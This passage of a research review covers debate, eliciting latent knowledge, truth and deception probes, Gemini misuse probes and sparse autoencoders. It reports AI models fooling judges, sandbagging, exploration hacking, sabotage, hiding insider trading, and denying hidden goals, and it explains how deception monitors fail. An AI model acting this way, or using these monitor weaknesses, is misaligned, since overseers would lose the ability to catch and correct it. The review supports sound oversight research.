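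By 2026 researchers were running the full procedure with reinforcement learning. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. In the main version of the game, one copy of the model solved a competition-style mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

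Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as happens when RLHF over-optimises a reward model. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver kept most of its gains. The solver's best accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic and 74.7 percent with it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues considered stability more important than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

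This worked only after they limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues concluded that a debater will probably fool the judge unless the rules prevent it.

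*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes training an open 30-billion-parameter model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose to a level between that of a model trained without a critic and that of one trained on the correct answers. Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version of the game, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The plotted results came from one run of each setup, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

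These failures show a weakness in debate's design that *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also discusses. Training rewards debaters for persuading the judge, which doesn't always lead to the truth. Better rules can reduce this problem, for example by penalising a critic whose objection proves spurious, but debaters may find ways to exploit the new rules too.

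### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano described a problem that rules about length and turn order don't solve. A debater can make an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation. Both may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say where the argument goes wrong.

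Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 100 steps. One step is wrong, but nobody can tell which. An honest opponent who picks a step at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the error. Under the original rules, a debater who can't identify a flaw loses, even when the argument as a whole is plainly suspicious. The prime-counting debate avoids this problem because Bob can count the primes in each half and see which of Alice's counts is false.

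Giving the honest debater unlimited computing power would solve the problem in principle, and the original theory allowed it a huge amount. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduced that requirement with protocols in which the honest debater needs to simulate only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one simulates exponentially many. Unlike the original protocols, these also cover AI systems that behave partly at random. However, the guarantee applies to limited classes of problems, and obfuscated arguments remained a threat to debates that split a complicated question into parts.

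In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and co-authors introduced in 2025, the prover, Alice, breaks her argument into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to name the false one. In the example, he could put every step at 99 percent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is $0.99^{100}$, about 37 percent, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. Alice can object that he has misjudged a particular step, but if she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she has no good way to choose which step to challenge.

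If Bob instead puts each step in the example at 99.9 percent, the chance that all of them are true rises to about 90 percent. The verdict therefore depends on a difference of less than one percentage point per step, which nobody could reliably estimate. For this reason, prover-estimator debate works only for "stable" questions, where small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. According to Buhl and colleagues, it returns no answer to other questions, which is safe but not useful. For stable questions, according to the summary in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one.

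Theorists were still improving on this in October 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable questions. Its guarantee is stronger because the right strategy is best whatever the opponent does. Nobody yet knows how many important questions are stable, or how often trained models would produce obfuscated arguments.

### What a safety case would still need

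A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI research assistant inside an AI company, based on four claims that developers would have to establish before relying on debate.

**The model plays the game about as well as it can.** Training might appear to have finished while the model was still avoiding some winning arguments. For example, the model might deliberately hide a counterargument from people by never using it, so training would never reinforce it. Researchers call this deliberate avoidance exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests, such as training only the opponent for longer and checking whether the model's reward falls, but they don't know how to rule it out.

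**Playing well means answering correctly.** Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, requiring far too much computation to run, that works through every possible argument and has a simulated human judge assess each branch. Debate has to reach the same answers as this process, which requires a solution to obfuscated arguments and usually stability as well. The process itself also has to reach correct answers. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but shared biases won't. A debater might also use one term in different senses in different branches, and a judge who saw only one branch wouldn't notice. Some knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running, may not break down into arguments.

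To keep the model honest in use, the developer in the sketch continues to hold debates about the model's real work and retrains it on the results. This part of the argument is fairly straightforward as long as mistakes do little enough harm that the developer can learn from them.

**The remaining errors can't cause a disaster.** The proposed assistant does its experiments in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the developer resets regularly. A series of debates checks each research paper before anyone uses it. Buhl and colleagues thought it plausible that sabotaging research under these conditions would take many bad actions. They accepted that this probably wouldn't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, where a single action might be catastrophic.

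Even a complete argument of this kind would not cover some risks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that a debater can follow the rules, answer honestly and still disclose information in the transcript that it shouldn't. In their summary of the sketch, Buhl and colleagues said that the UK AI Security Institute planned to greatly expand research on debate and work on the gaps in the argument.

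### Adoption

Debate narrowly meets the standard for use inside laboratories, because staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used it in research on their own companies' models. Kenton and colleagues describe a controlled experiment on mathematics problems and don't report that Google trained a released Gemini model this way. None of the other studies described here reports a released model trained through debate either, so the evidence doesn't support a higher rating as of October 2026.

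Researchers working on debate are still pursuing its original aim of supervising systems that judges can't check unaided, so debate is more an active part of an ambitious program than a by-product of one. Model-written critiques, which were partly inspired by debate, are more widely used in ordinary practice, and they don't require anyone to show that honesty wins a contest between two trained debaters.

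## Reading truth from a model's internal activity

Debate, critiques and step-by-step feedback all judge a model by what it writes. A model that has learned to write what its judges like could pass these tests even when its activations contain the information that its answer is wrong. Researchers look for such information with probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true. In its work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), ARC asked how anyone could trust a probe's output when people can't check the answer. Google now uses probes in Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks, not to detect Gemini lying.

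### The guarded diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu explained ELK with a vault that protects a diamond. Suppose a network has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the vault's doors, locks and traps. The owner picks a sequence whose predicted video shows the diamond still in place. But the video would look the same if a thief had taken the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video well, the network probably has to keep track of the thief and the screen, so its activations may encode the fact that the diamond is gone.

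The owner therefore trains a reporter, which reads the network's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter is trained on cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would fit those cases perfectly. A direct reporter translates what the network has computed about the diamond, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

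| What happened | Direct reporter | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is visibly gone | No | No | No |
| The diamond is gone, but a screen shows a picture of it | No | Yes | Yes |

More data doesn't solve the problem, because people can label the last case correctly only if they already know about the screen. If they don't, their wrong label rewards the human simulator. The developer needs some other reason to expect training to produce a direct reporter, for example that it is simpler than a human simulator. ARC considered several such reasons and paid prizes for outside proposals in 2022, but didn't get a full solution.

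### Contrast-consistent search

If human labels can mislead a reporter, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth by its logical structure instead. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and the researchers expected few other things represented in a language model to follow that rule. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works like this:

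1. Write each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Run the language model on both versions and record its activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" recordings from each "Yes" recording, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the probe might simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a probe to turn each recording into a probability that the statement is true. Call these $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version.

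The probe trains to reduce this loss, averaged over all the questions:

$$\text{loss} = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2$$

The first term measures inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to one. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". These sum to 1.1, so the first term is $0.1^2$, or 0.01. The second term penalises a lack of confidence. It is the square of the smaller probability, $0.2^2$ or 0.04, which brings the loss to 0.05.

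Without the confidence term, a probe could output 0.5 for every statement and have zero loss. The confidence term raises that loss to $0.5^2$, or 0.25. The consistency term is also needed, because a probe that gave every statement a probability of 0 would have zero confidence loss, but its consistency loss would be 1.

To answer a question, the method averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which in the example gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85. But a probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would have the same loss of 0.05, so the method divides the questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "Yes". When scoring the method, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading matched the correct answers better. This relies slightly on labels, though they also described a way to avoid it.

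The researchers tested the method on ten sets of questions, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and completing stories. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly, and adjusting their answers so that half were "yes", gave 67.2 percent. When the researchers reworded the questions, the probe's accuracy varied about half as much as the accuracy of the direct answers. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7 percent, so the unsupervised method missed much of the available information.

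In another test, the researchers first showed the models a series of wrongly answered questions to encourage more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe on its activations stayed above 80 percent. The UnifiedQA result came closest to ELK's aim, because the probe still identified right answers that the model had stopped giving.

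### What the search finds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind hoped to use CCS to detect deception by comparing what a model seemed to know with what it said. After a long effort, they concluded that CCS finds the most prominent feature of the data, which may or may not be knowledge.

A proof shows that the loss used in CCS doesn't single out truth. Questions can be sorted into two groups by any rule, such as whether they begin with "What". A probe could then call the "Yes" answer true for every question in the first group and the "No" answer true for every question in the second. Its answers would be perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss would be zero, even though they would have nothing to do with the facts. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the simple probes in CCS can take this form or that training would produce them.

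The team tested this by adding the word "banana" to half of the question pairs and "shed" to the rest. CCS often produced a probe that detected which word was present. When the text included another person's opinion, the probe could learn to predict that opinion instead of the right answer. The researchers acknowledged that these additions were crude, but real data can contain patterns that nobody has noticed. Ordinary prompts weren't a safe default either, since CCS became much more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt told the model to imagine it was a very literal professor.

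The team also tried an even simpler method, which sorted the differences between each question's "Yes" and "No" activations into two clusters without checking for consistency. On Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, this method did about as well as CCS and varied less between runs. Consistency therefore seems to have contributed little to the original results.

Farquhar and colleagues also doubted that better consistency rules would fix the approach. A capable model can represent what many other people or agents believe, and each of those sets of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own. This is ELK's human simulator problem extended to many possible humans. Their evidence for this was weak, because they tried to show CCS discovering the mistaken beliefs of a political group and got only inconsistent results. They estimated a greater than 95 percent chance that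 CCS itself would not directly help alignment, and about a 70 percent chance that unsupervised consistency methods in general would not.

### Probes trained with labels

Farquhar and colleagues accepted that labels are a sensible starting point when the worst case doesn't apply. People can label many statements as true or false, train a probe on them, and test whether it works on other statements.

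Researchers usually report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. With 10 lies and 10 honest answers, there are 100 ways to pair a lie with an honest answer, and a probe that scores the lie higher in 88 of those pairs has an AUROC of 0.88. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe below 0.5 tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

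#### Quirky models

For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition set, the error was to raise the first digit of the total by one, so the model learned to mark 35 + 42 = 87 as true for Bob and false for Alice. The team made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

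The probes were trained only on Alice's examples and tested on Bob's. Probes on the middle layers still mostly gave the right answer when the model gave Bob's. The best kind recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between a probe that matched Bob's errors and one that matched the truth. In a harder test, the probe was trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, because in practice people can label only what they can check. It recovered 75 percent of the gap, raising the average AUROC from 0.53 to a little under 0.8, while CCS recovered 54 percent.

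Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector that looked only for unusual activations, without any examples of Bob's errors. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. A developer could use such a detector to decide when not to trust a model, even without knowing the right answer.

These results show that a model's internal activity can contain usable information about the truth even when its output is something else. They are weaker evidence on the central concern of ELK. People know the answers to the test questions, so a probe that tracked human belief would also do well. The models had also learned the facts long before light fine-tuning trained them to reproduce Bob's mistakes. A model trained throughout to give answers its judges liked might store facts differently.

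#### From truth to deception

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to detect the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes their method. The researchers gave a model the same true statement twice, such as one about blue whales, with instructions to pretend to be an honest person the first time and a deceptive one the second. They then trained a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart, leaving out the last few words so that it couldn't rely on whether the finished statement was true.

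In 2025 this simple probe scored above 0.96 on tests in which a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. But it sometimes flagged honest answers, and follow-up work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader comparison by Anthropic. It used five situations in which versions of Claude made statements they had shown they could recognise as false. One model followed secret instructions written in code and had learned to deny doing so. Another gave wrong answers when the user seemed to want to cause harm. The researchers didn't let the techniques use labels from the test situations, because a developer wouldn't have labels for the lies that matter most.

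Showing a model the conversation and asking whether it contained false statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated examples of honesty and then asking it the same kind of question gave 0.88, the best result of any method, including probes.

Wang and colleagues dropped truth probes after they did badly in early trials on two of the five situations. The team repeated part of Apollo's experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with similar settings and got an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.964 in the original, which used a Llama model. Reading only the last word raised the team's result to 0.816. They thought honesty might be unusually hard to probe for, and warned that more dedicated work might overturn their negative results. However, a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler parts, separated truth from lies perfectly in one of the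 five situations.

### Stress tests

Much of the 2026 research asks what deception probes respond to when they seem to work.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They varied the facts, the layer, the words the probe read and the instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive. The instructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the probes' scores. With Apollo's wording, the average AUROC over ten tests was 0.689. The best single wording raised it to 0.721. Picking the best wording for each test raised it to 0.797, but that figure is an upper bound because the researchers picked the wordings after seeing the results. They concluded that a developer should decide which kind of deception it wants to detect and train a probe for that.

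In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes on four newer Gemma models separated honest from deceptive answers almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The scores fell sharply when the models answered in a style missing from the probes' training data, such as poetry or slang. Adding four styles to that data brought the AUROC on four other styles back to about 0.98, so narrow training data had caused much of the drop.

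Kumar also found a problem that is harder to fix. In 29 to 41 percent of the supposedly deceptive training examples, the model had answered correctly despite instructions to lie, and the probe scored these answers as highly as the real lies. The probe may therefore be detecting the instruction to lie, which would make it of little use against a model that lies without being told to.

#### Role-play

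A model playing a flat-earther will say that the Earth is flat. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a lie if the same model says otherwise as an ordinary assistant, because the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. But Natarajan and colleagues treat it as a mistake when a detector flags harmless role-play. A probe can't satisfy both definitions, so a developer has to decide what counts as a lie before judging whether a lie detector works.

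Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given while the models played one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. On a 70-billion-weight Llama model, most of the eight earlier probes they tested did reasonably well at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But in that test every false answer came with a character's instructions and every true one with an assistant's, so a probe could score well by recognising the instructions.

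The researchers then put the true answers under the character's instructions too. The score of a probe based on asking the model whether it has just lied fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so the probe usually ranked the true answer as the lie. One of Apollo's probes dropped from 0.86 to 0.44.

To find out why, they built tests that separate truth from things that often go with it. One question asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The model's prepared answer was either "(13)", which is correct but ignores the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes scored the wrong answer higher. They were apparently detecting obedience, since honest answers in their training data were usually obedient too. Every earlier probe failed at least one of three such tests.

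Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases in which the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It passed all three tests and scored 0.98 on the characters, with or without the matching instructions. Its perfect scores on the tests are weak evidence because they designed its training data around those tests, but its success with the characters is better evidence. They expect other misleading patterns to turn up. On one of the other models, an older probe passed all three tests and still failed with the characters.

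#### Catching sabotage

The most encouraging result came in October 2026 from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI. To address the problem of narrow training data, they gathered 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, with half the conversations containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They also trained larger probes that combine activations from several layers and many words.

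The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. In some runs they also told the agent to carry out a hidden task the user hadn't asked for. After each step they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the reply, first as "No" and then as "Yes". They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies as the alarm. CCS uses a similar pairing, but this probe was trained on labels.

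On a set of tests called SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agent's actions. On a second set, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These differences are small, but the practical difference was larger. With the alarm set to go off on 1 percent of harmless steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large model. The probes kept improving with more training data, with no sign of levelling off.

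The comparison is limited because the monitors were given the agents' actions but not their written reasoning. Some commercial models also did poorly as monitors because they blocked too many of the requests. The agents sabotaged their tasks because researchers told them to, so it is unclear how well the probes would work on a model that had its own reasons for sabotage.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models with hidden goals that they had learned to deny. The text alone can't reveal a lie in these cases, because a model with the goal and one without it may write the same denial. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 on five of eight such models. Probing still didn't clearly beat asking the model if it had been truthful. The probe's median over the eight models was 0.908, while the model's leaning between "yes" and "no" gave 0.913.

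One of these models steered business customers towards a fictional company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94 percent of its false denials and wrongly flagged 2 percent of its honest ones, for an AUROC of 0.997. When the instructions said the user was on the free tier, where the model behaved normally, the probe caught only 2 percent of denials of the same goal. An auditor who questioned the model as a free user would therefore probably miss the goal. The researchers suggested that in this setting the model might, in a sense, not believe it had the goal.

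If 100 out of 100,000 answers were lies, even the probe with the better figure would raise almost 2,000 false alarms along with 94 correct ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that false alarms may be a problem and recommend using probes as one part of a monitoring system.

### The probes in Gemini

Google's probes detect prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack, which is easier than detecting lies because cybersecurity experts can label examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was that harmful requests closely resemble the everyday questions of programmers and people who defend computer systems.

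#### Why they are cheap

A company can also ask a second language model to read every prompt, but that could double the cost of answering. A probe reuses activations that Gemini computes anyway. In its simplest form it multiplies the activations $x_j$ at each word or word fragment by a list of learned weights $w$, adds up the results, and averages over all $n$ positions in the prompt:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j$$

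If the score passes a threshold, the company can intervene before Gemini replies. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model do the same check.

#### Making them hold up

Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million word fragments, and averaging a probe's scores over every fragment can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. If the ten fragments of a harmful request each score 5 and the prompt's other 990 fragments score zero, the average is 0.05, which looks harmless. Probes trained on short prompts missed nearly every harmful request in long ones.

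Training on long prompts solved this but required 22 times the resources. The researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. Taking the single highest score avoids the dilution but gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to be flagged, and one version flagged 82 percent of such prompts. Their final design takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten fragments and keeps the highest average, which is 5 in the example.

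| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmful short prompts missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Chosen probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

The overall error covers nine kinds of test and weights a false alarm on ordinary use ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The chosen probe's error is close to that of a full language model. The researchers also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and sending only doubtful ones to the language model. One such combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

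Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of prompt missing from the training data. The probe's design mattered far more than luck in training. Choosing the best of 100 training runs reduced the error only slightly, while moving from the simplest design to the best one reduced it more than 13 times as much. Another Google system automatically searched about 2,500 designs and found similar solutions. These improvements do little against attackers who adapt to the defence, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

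They report that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Those probes may differ from the ones in the experiments.

### Whether the Gemini probes came from ELK

Kramár and colleagues credit linear probes to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced them in 2016, five years before the ELK report. Alain and Bengio used them to find out what information a network holds at each layer. Kramár and colleagues say later researchers turned this diagnostic tool into a safety monitor, and their own work builds directly on Anthropic's research into monitoring that uses little compute. They cite neither the ELK report nor the CCS paper, and they say their aim is to stop misuse with little compute.

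Rohin Shah worked on both the critique of CCS and the paper about the Gemini probes. Vikrant Varma, who helped lead the critique, supplied engineering tools for the Gemini project. Interest in ELK may therefore have helped Google DeepMind build its skill with probes, but Google also had an obvious commercial reason to want a cheap filter.

The task also lacks ELK's defining difficulty, because the developer has correct labels. Experts can read a prompt and say whether it asks for help with an attack. A probe that learned to predict their opinion would do what Google wanted, but in ELK's vault example it would be the human simulator, the failure ELK tries to avoid.

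Truth and deception probes have a better-documented link to ELK. Mallen and colleagues present their work as an extension of it, and Wang and colleagues name it as the theoretical basis of theirs. Burns and colleagues start from the same problem, that people may reward false text when they can't check it. ELK supplied the question but not the tool, which came from diagnostic probing, as Mallen and colleagues' citation of Alain and Bengio shows. Other researchers, including Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, were also training probes on true and false statements by 2023. Apollo used Azaria and Mitchell's collection of facts.

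### Levels of adoption

Truth probes only just count as being in use inside laboratories. Google DeepMind tried CCS on Chinchilla, and Anthropic tried truth probes on Claude in 2025, but both teams abandoned the methods they tested. Wang and colleagues say that probing has helped in safety audits of leading models, but they do not say that those probes detected truth. The FAR.AI results may revive interest, but they come from work on open models outside the companies that made them, so they count as research.

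According to Google's own statement about Gemini, misuse probes were part of a shipped product by 2026. Researchers were already using diagnostic probes outside AI safety before ARC wrote its report, so that wider use can't be credited to ELK.

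## Sparse autoencoders for finding features inside models

Unlike a probe, which detects only the property it was trained to detect, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then work out what each feature stands for. The technique came out of the attempt to reverse-engineer whole neural networks, and it has disappointed many people who hoped it would achieve that. But researchers in social science, biology and other fields now use it to find patterns they hadn't thought to look for.

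### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a unit in a network that outputs one activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a model harder to interpret than if each neuron stood for one concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and co-authors had already found in 2013 that single neurons in image models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

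In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data to see how a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which they called superposition. One network had two dimensions and five concepts to store. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was rare, it stored more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles. Directions that partly overlap cause interference between concepts, but rare concepts seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

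A neuron can respond to several concepts even without superposition. A network could store one concept as the activations (1, 1) of two neurons and another as (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### How an SAE works

Let $x$ be the list of activations at one point in a model. The encoder turns it into a longer list $f$, with one number for each feature in the dictionary:

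$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ to reduce

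$$\text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared error in the reconstructed activations. The second penalizes every feature in use, so the SAE learns to describe each input with only a few features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model has two activations and stores three concepts: Korean text in the direction (1, 0), citations in (−0.6, 0.8) and computer code in (−0.6, −0.8). An SAE has learned these three directions, and its encoder scores an input by taking the dot product of the input with each direction, with all biases set to zero.

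| Text | Activations | Encoder scores | After ReLU | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (2, 0) | 2, −1.2, −1.2 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Citation | (−1.2, 1.6) | −1.2, 2, −0.56 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| Code | (−1.2, −1.6) | −1.2, −0.56, 2 | 0, 0, 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| Korean citation | (0.8, 1.6) | 0.8, 0.8, −1.76 | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | (0.32, 0.64) |

You can't tell a citation from code by the first activation alone, because it is −1.2 for both. The SAE separates them and rebuilds the activations exactly. It does worse on a citation in Korean. It activates the right two features, but at 0.8 instead of 2, so the rebuilt activations are 40 percent of their proper size. If such texts are rare, this error adds little to the average loss.

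Researchers can also edit a feature and pass the result back to the model. If $f'$ is the edited list, the new activations are

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f'-f)$$

This formula keeps the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Replacing $x$ with the decoder's output would mix the effects of the edit and the reconstruction error, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

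### Choices for the user

Someone training an SAE must first choose where in the model to record activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used layer 19 of Meta's Llama-3-8B for the SAE it describes in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. Editing some features reliably changed the model's output, while editing others that looked very similar did almost nothing. Goodfire suspected that the concepts behind the ineffective features were spread over several layers, so an SAE at one layer captured only part of each.

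The training text matters too. Goodfire wanted features that would be useful in a chatbot, and it got better ones from a large set of real chat conversations than from web text.

A larger dictionary makes finer distinctions. Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* describes dictionaries ranging from 512 to more than 131,000 features. A small one had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and a larger one had three, each with a slightly different role. This makes it hard to say how many concepts a model has. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs for image models on pairs of pictures that differed in one attribute, and found that moderate dictionary sizes gave the most interpretable features.

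The user must also choose how to keep the features sparse. The penalty in the loss above has a side effect. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, lowering the Korean feature from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error and saves 0.005 in penalty, so training makes features slightly too weak. Several other rules avoid this:

- TopK keeps the $K$ largest features for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK shares one budget among a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.
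- JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a feature counts as absent.
- Gated SAEs decide whether a feature is present separately from estimating its strength.

A sparse autoencoder can miss most of the features if a setting is badly chosen. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4 percent of them when $K$, the number of features it can use for each input, was 20, but only 23.4 percent when $K$ was 50. Nobody knows the right $K$ for a real language model.

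Finally, the features need labels, and there are far too many for people to write by hand. Goodfire showed Claude a range of texts that activated a feature and asked what the texts had in common. Each label was scored on whether a language model could use it to tell a text that activated the feature from one that didn't. The procedure often failed on influential features that were active on punctuation, because Claude tended to describe the punctuation mark when the feature held information about the surrounding text.

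*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in these scores to choices in the labelling procedure. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a plain average over all features can hide a few uninterpretable ones that are active on a large share of inputs. They suggest giving more weight to features that are active more often.

### From reverse-engineering to public dictionaries

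Reverse-engineering a network starts with breaking it into parts, and superposition suggested that neurons were the wrong parts. Chris Olah, who did much to start the reverse-engineering program, co-wrote the superposition paper. A year later, *Towards Monosemanticity* presented SAE features as better parts and a path to breaking complex networks into understandable pieces. Its SAE split 512 neurons in a one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features.

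In 2024, AI companies trained SAEs on larger models. Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It then amplified that feature to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge whatever the question. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma models, with up to about a million features each. Smith and colleagues describe the ambitious hope behind this kind of research, that SAEs would capture a canonical set of the true concepts inside a model.

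Researchers outside Anthropic also thought of SAEs. Lee Sharkey published an interim report on them in 2022, and he and Hoagy Cunningham published a full paper with others in 2023. But they were responding to Anthropic's account of superposition, so their work also descends from the reverse-engineering program.

#### What the program borrowed

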